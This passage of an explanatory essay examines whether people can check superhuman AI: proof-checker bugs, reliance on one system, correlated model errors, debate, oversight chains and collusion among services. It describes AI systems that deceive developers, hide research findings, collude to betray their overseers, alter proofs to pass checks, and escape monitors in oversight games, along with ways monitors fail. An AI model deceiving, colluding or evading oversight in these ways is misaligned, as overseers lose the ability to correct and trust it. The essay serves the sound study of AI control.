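The guarantee does depend on the kernel. In July 2026, the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a programming error. The proof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker, which had a different error. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

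They have since made such failures much less likely. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. People can run all the kernels on the same proof, so a false proof would have to exploit an error in each one to pass. An author might also cheat by assuming the result as an extra axiom, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for authors, includes confirming that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

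### What people still have to read

Lean's kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement says what they meant. According to the official Lean manual, the software cannot make that judgement.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version in code that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do little harm, since Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the author claims is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

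In October 2026 OpenAI published Lean code for about 290 of its AI-written mathematics results, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* found the same problem on a small scale. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the website's own proofs, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the code had proved.

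Sometimes the statement itself is long. A reader must read about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal classification of finite simple groups. That is roughly one line for every 7,700 in the proof, so the checker saves people nearly all the reading. But the Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the checker accepted the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made such an intricate theorem false.

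A person who reads the English version of a proof may also be reading a different argument from the one the kernel checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean version does not correspond to the written proof. An AI that translates a paper into Lean may change the meaning of a step to make the code pass. The formal theorem still holds, but it does not show that the explanation people read is correct. For similar reasons, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

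### Why goals, forecasts and policies lack such a checker

A formal proof needs an exact statement and a set of axioms that everyone accepts. Compression software suits this well because its main requirement, that unpacking a file must return the original, is easy to state. The malaria adviser's recommendation is much harder to put in this form.

Suppose the adviser forecasts that the release would save at least five million lives in twenty years. A kernel could confirm that this number follows from a mathematical model of mosquitoes, infections and human behaviour, but not that the model is accurate, because that depends on facts about the world. People will find out whether the forecast was right only after the mosquitoes are gone. A good record on short-term forecasts would be some evidence of the adviser's skill, but weaker evidence that it can forecast an event that has never happened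 before.

The recommendation also depends on terms such as "acceptable ecological harm". Someone could define this term in code and get it subtly wrong, as in the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. A mathematician can show that the faulty version is false by substituting zeros, but with a poor definition of harm, the proof would still be valid and no calculation would reveal the problem.

Goals are the furthest from having a checker. A proof can show that two aims conflict or that a plan breaks a written rule, and both would help the ministry. It cannot show how many human lives must be saved to justify the loss of a species, because people do not agree on axioms that would settle the question.

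Formal checking could still make the ministry's task much smaller. If 950,000 of the million steps were arithmetic, computer code or pure deduction, a machine could verify them, leaving people to check the 50,000 definitions, factual premises and value judgements. At five minutes per step, 50 people could do this in about two weeks. Other AI systems might help them, for example by arguing for and against a doubtful premise.

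There would still be some factual premises that nobody could judge, however long the reviewers spent on them. The ministry could then ask the adviser for a plan that relied on fewer of these, such as a trial release on a remote island. The trial would test some of the ecological forecasts before the irreversible step, provided no mosquitoes escaped. But it would take years, and people elsewhere would die of malaria in the meantime. The staff would have to weigh those deaths against the chance that the adviser is wrong, which they cannot estimate well.

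## Relying on one system that humans cannot check

A ministry that could not judge the malaria adviser's reasoning would normally ask for a second opinion, as a patient who doubts one surgeon can see another. But a second opinion would be little help if no other system were as capable, or if every adviser the ministry could ask were a copy of the first.

Single-mind dependence is reliance on one AI system, or on copies of one, for judgements that no independent party can check. An independent party reaches its own conclusion, and its mistakes have different causes from the system's. It must also understand the question well enough to check the answer. Dependence applies to particular judgements, so a country might depend on one system for its forecasts of the climate in 2100 and still be able to check the system's arithmetic.

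### Copies, relatives and weaker rivals

Having many copies of one model vote on an answer does not correct the errors they share. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, 20 through random slips and 80 because of false beliefs it acquired in training. If a million copies vote on each answer, the vote corrects nearly all of the 20 random errors and none of the other 80.

Copies that keep learning are harder to classify as one system or many. Working Through AI's *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future with superhuman AI, imagines billions of copies of a system called SuperMind. Their weights drift apart as they gain different experience, and the essay places them somewhere between one entity and a population of slightly different ones. Such copies could correct mistakes they had picked up separately, but they would keep any flaw they started with until experience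 happened to expose it.

A model watched by a copy of itself is a similar case. The copy may notice a slip the original made late in a long task, but it has the same beliefs and probably the same aims.

Copies are more useful for exposing lies. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, researchers isolate several earlier versions of a suspect system and ask each the same questions. The versions contradict one another because they can't coordinate their lies. This is plausible, since honest answers would tend to match without coordination. But the test would miss an error that all the copies shared, because their honest answers would still agree.

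Suppose instead that one developer offers three models, each trained partly on the others' output. If one of them wrongly says that bats would cope without mosquitoes, the others may have learned this from its text, so their agreement adds little evidence. They can still correct each other on subjects where their training differed. The ministry therefore needs to know how likely a mistake in one model is to occur in the other two, which it can't work out from the number of models.

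The reverse problem arises when one dominant system exists beside many weak ones. The weak systems may be fully independent of it but not competent enough to check all its work. They can verify work that is easier to check than to produce, such as a formal proof, but they can't judge claims about the ecology of a continent without mosquitoes any better than the ministry's staff can.

### Singletons, monopolies and experts

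The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government, a dictatorship or a machine. The term concerns who has the final say, whereas single-mind dependence concerns whose judgement nobody can check. A democratic world government that consulted ten unrelated AI systems would be a singleton without this dependence. The dependence could also arise without a singleton, for example if two hundred sovereign countries all took advice from one model.

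A monopoly is about who owns or sells something. One company could build several systems with different data and teams, and three rival companies could all license the same model. Monopoly still makes reliance on one system more likely, because training one model and selling copies costs less than training several.

Relying on a system that humans cannot check most closely resembles ordinary reliance on experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something because an expert does, even for someone who lacks the evidence and could not assess it. Scientists do this too. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper whose 99 authors had to rely on one another because none of them could have done all the work.

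Human experts have rivals who gain by finding their mistakes. They also have track records that people can check, such as whether a surgeon's patients recover. Someone who trusts a physicist is trusting a community of physicists who could have objected. A superhuman system without equals has no such community.

### Why readable reasoning leaves the dependence in place

The argument has five premises:

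1. People can read only a small part of what a very capable system writes, so they leave most of the reading to AI.
2. If the AI that does the reading is the same system or a copy of it, the check is not independent.
3. An honest mistake, or a slightly wrong value, looks like sound reasoning to the system that has it.
4. If no rival is equally capable, nobody else can notice the mistake.
5. Once institutions rely on the system, withdrawing it becomes very costly.

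The amount of reasoning alone would make it hard for humans to check. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed, doing the work of 15 million people. If reading their reasoning took a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it, the developer would need 1.5 million full-time readers. METR's three investigators already had to leave most of their reading to AI after the Hugging Face incident.

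People don't have to read everything, though. They can find common faults by reading random samples, and a ministry could insist that humans read all the reasoning behind a few major decisions, such as the release of the mosquitoes. This works well when the major decisions are few and easy to identify. It works less well for a system that runs a power grid or a research laboratory, where the step that matters could be anywhere and someone has to choose which passages people see.

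Working Through AI's essay describes a scenario in which Alice, the head of the company that owns SuperMind, can't follow the system's research. Her assistant Bob, itself a copy of SuperMind, works overnight to turn the research into demonstrations she can understand. If Alice relied only on Bob, she would be trusting SuperMind to check itself, so AIs from another company examine Bob's work and question Bob about its intentions.

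A developer without an outside system could use one of its own older models to check a newer one. This would help against deception, because the older model may not share the newer one's aims. But the older model may have learned the same errors from the same data, and it may fail to follow the hardest parts of the newer model's reasoning.

If a system makes an honest mistake, such as holding a wrong belief about bats, its written reasoning will contain no sign of deception for a reader to find. A well-designed system would write down its doubts, which would show people where to look for mistakes, but this would not help with mistakes it makes confidently.

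People can judge the adviser's goal more easily than its reasoning about ecology, but they may miss a small error in its values. An adviser that gives slightly too little weight to deaths fifty years from now might recommend a different policy, although no single step in its reasoning would look strange.

Results can expose a system's mistakes, so the premise that nobody can notice a mistake without an equally capable rival is too strong. Working Through AI compares people who direct a superhuman system to consumers, who can't make the products they use but can often tell when one is broken. If a system forecast the next day's weather, anyone could soon check its record against the actual weather.

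*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the limits of judging a system by its track record. It draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand such an authority, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost gives two reasons this may be difficult with a superhuman system. Its interventions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise, and it may understand the measures of success well enough to influence its own score. The first problem would arise even if the system were completely honest. The premise that humans cannot check the system therefore holds for decisions that are rare, slow to show results or impossible to undo.

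As for withdrawal, suppose the ministry has used its adviser for ten years without replacing the epidemiologists who retired. Rost describes three ways such a system's role could grow. Legislatures may give it more work because it did the earlier work well. In an emergency it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because the result was good. Problems also overlap, so a system in charge of malaria soon has reasons to get involved in farming and trade.

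Institutions can prepare for this by keeping trained staff, practising working without the system and giving its mandate an expiry date. Ancient Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and Cincinnatus, whom Rost gives as the classic example, resigned after sixteen days. But Rome had a working government to return to. Competition also makes a fallback harder to maintain. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains that in the scenario's worse ending a country that refuses to put its AIs in charge loses to one that does.

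Accepting these objections narrows the argument from everything a superhuman system might do to judgements that are important, beyond human competence and hard to score by results. Many of the questions on which people would most want superhuman advice call for such judgements.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the better one depends on readable reasoning. An American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which reasons in activations that neither people nor older models can interpret. Warning signs suggest it is working against its developers, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

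OpenBrain first turns off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts, so they have to message each other in English. Interviews with isolated versions then show that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries about interpretability, and the company shuts it down. Its researchers build a new model, Safer-1, which has to reason in English, and they avoid training that reasoning to look good. These restrictions make Safer-1 less useful for AI research, which it speeds up 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

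| Model | Date in the scenario | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No, but people would notice it plotting |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes, after researchers used Safer-1's reasoning to improve the training |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Not fully, but Safer-2 can | Researchers accept the argument that it is safe |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No, people rely on earlier models | Opinions differ, and AIs wrote most of the tests |

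People can read the leading model's reasoning for only about four months. After that, OpenBrain returns to an architecture like Agent-4's and relies on each model to check the next. A blind spot in Safer-2 could let a flawed Safer-3 pass inspection. According to the scenario, if Safer-4 is misaligned, the alignment team will have no way of knowing "until it's too late".

OpenBrain's system also has few rivals left by then. The US president uses emergency powers to shut down the most advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. An enlarged committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president, must approve any change to the document that says how the AIs should behave.

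People can still verify some things. Committee members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models and see who asked for what. Researchers can read experiment reports and argue about them. But neither group can tell whether Safer-4's advice is good, and Safer-3 was already advising the president on foreign policy and OpenBrain's chief executive on most decisions.

China's position in the story is worse. Its system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, and American diplomats warn Chinese officials about it. The officials suspect a trick, run tests on their own computers and find nothing wrong, but by then DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security on those computers for some time. China has access to a second opinion from an equally advanced system, but that system belongs to its main adversary, so the officials have good reason to ignore that opinion.

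All of this is fiction, so it is evidence only of what informed people find plausible. It is still useful because the authors were looking for a good outcome. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write an ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but everything they wrote seemed unrealistic. In the story, OpenBrain's methods happen to work, but nobody can be confident beforehand that they will.

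### What its authors have changed since

The authors never recommended the slowdown ending. They published their recommendation in July 2026 as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, whereas the slowdown ending puts one company far ahead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors list concentrated AI power among the problems that a slower pace would reduce.

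Kokotajlo discussed the plan in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*#253*). Several AIs from different companies would monitor every AI at work, and developers could change the training process so that models rely more on written reasoning. For most of the 2030s, AI would stay at the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks people can control AI at that level because a human expert can still say what the correct behaviour would have been. In effect, the plan keeps AI below the level at which people start to depend on a single system they cannot check, until researchers have a safer way past it.

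The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like this plan at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo mentions a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

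Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment was going somewhat worse than expected and governance somewhat better. The Hugging Face break-in was more serious than anything the scenario had described for 2026, but the US government had been more willing to confront AI companies than the government in the scenario.

### Why checks on power may fail together

*AI 2027* shows one way in which a society might lose its ability to check an AI system. Rost's paper, from April 2026, makes a more general argument. It asks six questions about any institution that holds power:

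- Is its authority legitimate?
- Does it answer for what it does?
- Can people correct it or shut it down?
- Can people contest its decisions, so that it cannot interfere with them arbitrarily?
- Does its role stay limited?
- Would the wider system survive its failure?

When one check on a human institution is weak, another can make up for it. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governors, and governments can replace them. Legislators can question the governors because, with help from their own economists, they understand enough about inflation to judge the bank's work.

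Rost then imagines a superintelligent system that is at least trying to do its job, under a narrow legal mandate that people may suspend and must regularly renew. Even so, citizens can't assess its reasons, overseers can't evaluate its performance, and nobody can contest its decisions effectively. Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from arbitrary power are lost together because all three depended on people's ability to evaluate the system independently. Three checks that each miss 10% of serious faults would all miss the same fault only once in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated, but could miss as many as 100 in 1,000 if they failed for the same reason.

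The paper separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it but not follow it. Readable reasoning deals with opacity. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible as well, because its advantage would come from operations that human minds can't perform. That may be too pessimistic, since some of the advantage could come from speed and from knowing many fields at once, and grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. Rost accepts that engineering might solve the problem if it turned out to be opacity alone.

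The conclusion may also be built into the method. The six questions come largely from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge those who govern them. Rost replies that the questions don't condemn everything, since they give varied results for existing institutions. This is a fair reply, but all of those institutions consist of people or, in one example, use a simple statistical tool. The paper also calls a gap in ability "radical" once it makes the usual checks stop working, so the claim that the checks fail across a radical gap is partly true by definition. The paper does add an explanation of why they would fail at the same time. Whether any actual AI system will open such a gap is a separate, empirical question.

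Rost considers only a single system, and suggests that several systems with different objectives could reduce some of these problems.

### The case for a single system

A single system also has advantages, mainly that it could end the race between developers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hurries because a competitor is two months behind. A developer with no competitor could spend two years on safety tests if it needed to.

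Responsibility would also be clearer with one system, because investigators would know whose records to demand. If twenty companies' systems trade, negotiate and write code together, each company can blame the others when something goes wrong.

Concentrating AI development in one project could also benefit safety work, because the best researchers would all have access to the most advanced model. When OpenBrain slows down, it brings in several dozen outside specialists, which gives it five times as much expertise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a future in which the US government takes direct control of developing AI that matches people in every cognitive area. It proposes seven safety features, which would be easier to introduce in one project than in a dozen competing companies.

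Finally, a single system has no peer to fight or conspire with. Two systems do conspire in the slowdown ending, where DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space, and Safer-4 accepts.

These are good reasons, but a national project would deliver only some of the benefits. It would remove domestic competitors but may alarm foreign ones. After OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals' computing power, China considers going to war to force a slowdown. Ending the race altogether would require a worldwide project or an agreement of the kind that *AI 2040* proposes. Clear responsibility is less useful if nobody can tell whether a bad result came from poor judgement or bad luck. And a team that concentrates on one model may never discover a flaw that a differently trained model would have made obvious.

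Most of the advantages come from having one authority that sets the pace and is responsible for the outcome. That authority could still train several systems separately and compare their advice, though this would take more computing power, and it would have to resist merging the systems once one was ahead. The last advantage does depend on having only one system, because several capable systems could come into conflict or make deals with each other.

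### Whoever controls the system

Even if the system's judgement were perfect, someone would still give it orders. Kokotajlo argues that if AIs eventually run almost the whole economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the AIs will control everything.

Rulers have so far needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak documents, which limits what a small group can do. *AI 2027* describes how AI could remove that limit by letting a leader replace reluctant subordinates with AIs that always obey. An executive could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to one person. A president or chief executive could also simply give the AIs orders from the top of the formal chain of command.

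Readable reasoning is a good defence against secret loyalty. A model that has to write out its plans in English will have difficulty hiding whom it serves, and in the slowdown ending this deters some committee members from trying to take over. Readable reasoning is much less effective against orders given openly. A model that helps to cancel an election may truthfully write that it is following an order from the person entitled to give it, but that person may also decide who gets to read the reasoning.

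The public in *AI 2027* can't see the logs that committee members share. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo proposes publishing how developers train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while keeping customers' conversations private. He compares this to the list of ingredients on food, which lets outsiders check a company's claims. Independent auditors would be a weaker substitute, since companies or governments might corrupt them. Spreading AI among several companies also helps, but he warns that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still act together. He doesn't think these measures would be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator.

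A well-meaning ruler would not remove the problem either. Rost applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. The slowdown ending leaves open what the committee does with such power. It may hand control of the AIs to Congress, or keep it permanently, with a superintelligent adviser to help its members find the way least likely to fail.

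## Whether several AI systems can check one another

If several systems were equally capable, a society could have them check one another instead of relying on just one. But extra systems help only if they catch mistakes that the first one misses.

### What independence means

Two checkers are independent if learning that one has missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it too. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their individual chances:

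P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses)

Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors will therefore all miss only 0.1% of them, or 100 out of 100,000.

Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses come from a flaw that all three share, such as the same false belief. All three then miss the same 2,000 of the 100,000 errors. Each checker also independently misses 8,000 of the other 98,000, and by chance about 53 of these are missed by all three. About 2,053 errors, or 2.05%, therefore get through, roughly twenty times as many as before.

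Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a flaw. Adding more checkers does little to prevent it. A fourth checker would cut undetected errors from 100 to 10 if the checkers were independent, but only from 2,053 to about 2,004 if they all shared the flaw.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for any two checkers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of errors:

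P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses 10% of errors, both will miss the same error 1% of the time when ρ is 0, but 3.7% of the time when ρ is 0.3. If one of them missed only 5%, the joint rate at a ρ of 0.3 would fall to about 2.5%.

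### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers once hoped to get independent versions of a program by having separate teams write them. A computer would run all the versions and use the result that most of them gave.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and ran each version on the same million random inputs. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two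 of those inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version, and all the shared faults the researchers examined appeared in versions from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. This may be because some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without contact. If the same is true of AI, training systems on different data would remove only some of their shared errors.

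*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents using models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

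Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three on only 131. But one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the failures behind the single-program average. Voting removed its unusual mistakes because two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, since at least two of their members failed on the same inputs.

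### Shared errors among language models

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate their models with the same tests. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors. More worryingly, so did the more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

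Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 points above the expected 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar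 mistakes.

They also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency, but a grader has no basis for marking an answer wrong if it has learned the same falsehood.

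Later studies measured whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although "wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

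Groups of checkers can also have the same correlations between pairs but differ in how often every checker fails at once. Suppose three checkers answer four questions. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, all of them miss question 1. If they instead miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, they never all miss the same question. In both cases, each checker misses two questions and each pair has one miss in common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a pattern like the first case among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs implied 2.3%. Because that 5.2% is only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8%.

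Forecasts are closer to what the malaria adviser would have to provide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, those three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The models are no longer current, but if newer ones are similar, a ministry would learn little more from consulting three companies' models than from consulting one.

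Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families made no consistent difference to how often both accepted a false statement, but that rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. For choosing models to check one another, measuring a pair's shared errors is therefore much more useful than checking who made the models.

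Such measurements normally need questions with known answers, which people don't have for superhuman work. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute in asking models about both a statement and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller, they share an error, which people can detect without knowing which statement is true. But this test misses the error if both models consistently accept the same false statement and reject its opposite.

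Very rare failures are even harder to measure. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that two checkers jointly miss fewer than one serious error in a million, a tester would need to try them on about three million serious errors without a single joint miss.

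### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs argue in front of a human. They take turns making short statements about a question, and the human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the AIs to win. Since one wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The human doesn't have to read all of the malaria adviser's million steps. If two debaters disagree about them, they can identify which half contains the disputed step, then which quarter, and so on, until after 20 rounds the human has a single step to judge. In complexity theory, a human judging alone can settle questions in the class NP, for which a short proof exists that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same human could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists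 believe is far larger. In an early experiment, two AIs competed to convince a program that recognised handwritten digits from only six pixels, which raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The original theory of debate assumed an honest debater with almost unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent with far more.

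A harder problem is that the honest debater may be unable to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could split a question into parts so that exactly one of its answers is wrong, but neither side can feasibly work out which. The halving procedure then fails because the honest debater doesn't know which half to choose. The paper proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the false one. This solves the problem in theory for some such arguments, but a human who has to make a decision may be left with a probability and no identifiable mistake.

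Experiments with people give debate modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the p-value given for this is 1.0, which provides no statistical support.

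*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges. In that study, the judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decides whether to reward the answer. The results may differ because assessing one proposed answer is easier than choosing between two persuasive speakers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the further problem that human judges have biases, which debaters trained to win would have an incentive to exploit.

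Even a perfect judge couldn't correct an error that both debaters share, and in many versions of debate the opponents are copies of one model. An opponent from another developer would be better, but the evidence on shared errors suggests the improvement could be small.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from UK AISI, sets out what would have to be true before a company could rely on debate to train a research AI not to sabotage its work. The argument needs four claims: the AI has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting it is used in can tolerate some errors. The last claim is reasonable for research that others can repeat, but not for an irreversible step such as releasing mosquitoes.

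### Chains of overseers

Another proposal is to build up trust in stages, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, with each model checking a somewhat stronger one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They then scored the models' skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that the Guard wins is

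1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) ÷ 400))

To measure general ability, the researchers used public ratings from people who compare models' answers. A 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They worked out how skill at each game rises with general ability, then calculated the best number of links in a chain spanning that gap.

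| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the deceiver in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest figure, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. However, the researchers told the stronger model to try to cheat, and a real model might not. Greater ability also helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in three of the four games, which suggests that developers could look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

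The researchers tested single links and calculated the results for whole chains, treating each link as separate. A chain succeeds only if every link does, so ten links that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time, if their failures are independent. Shared flaws make the odds harder to calculate and could be worse in practice, since a false belief in the first model might pass every later check. Using models from different developers might help. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker one's labels when the two made different mistakes.

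Chains are also vulnerable to collusion because each link usually has a single overseer. If that overseer prefers to approve its successor, no one else at that stage can object.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single superhuman agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed dividing the work among many AI services with limited tasks. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay, describes how they would work together, much as the parts of large human organisations already do. Several models compete to propose plans, and others compete to criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from these systems, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance with the law.

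An obvious worry is that the systems could collude to deceive the people who use them. Drexler's answer is that collusion depends on conditions that designers control:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Only a few systems need to take part | Many need to take part |
| Refusals | The plan survives if some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
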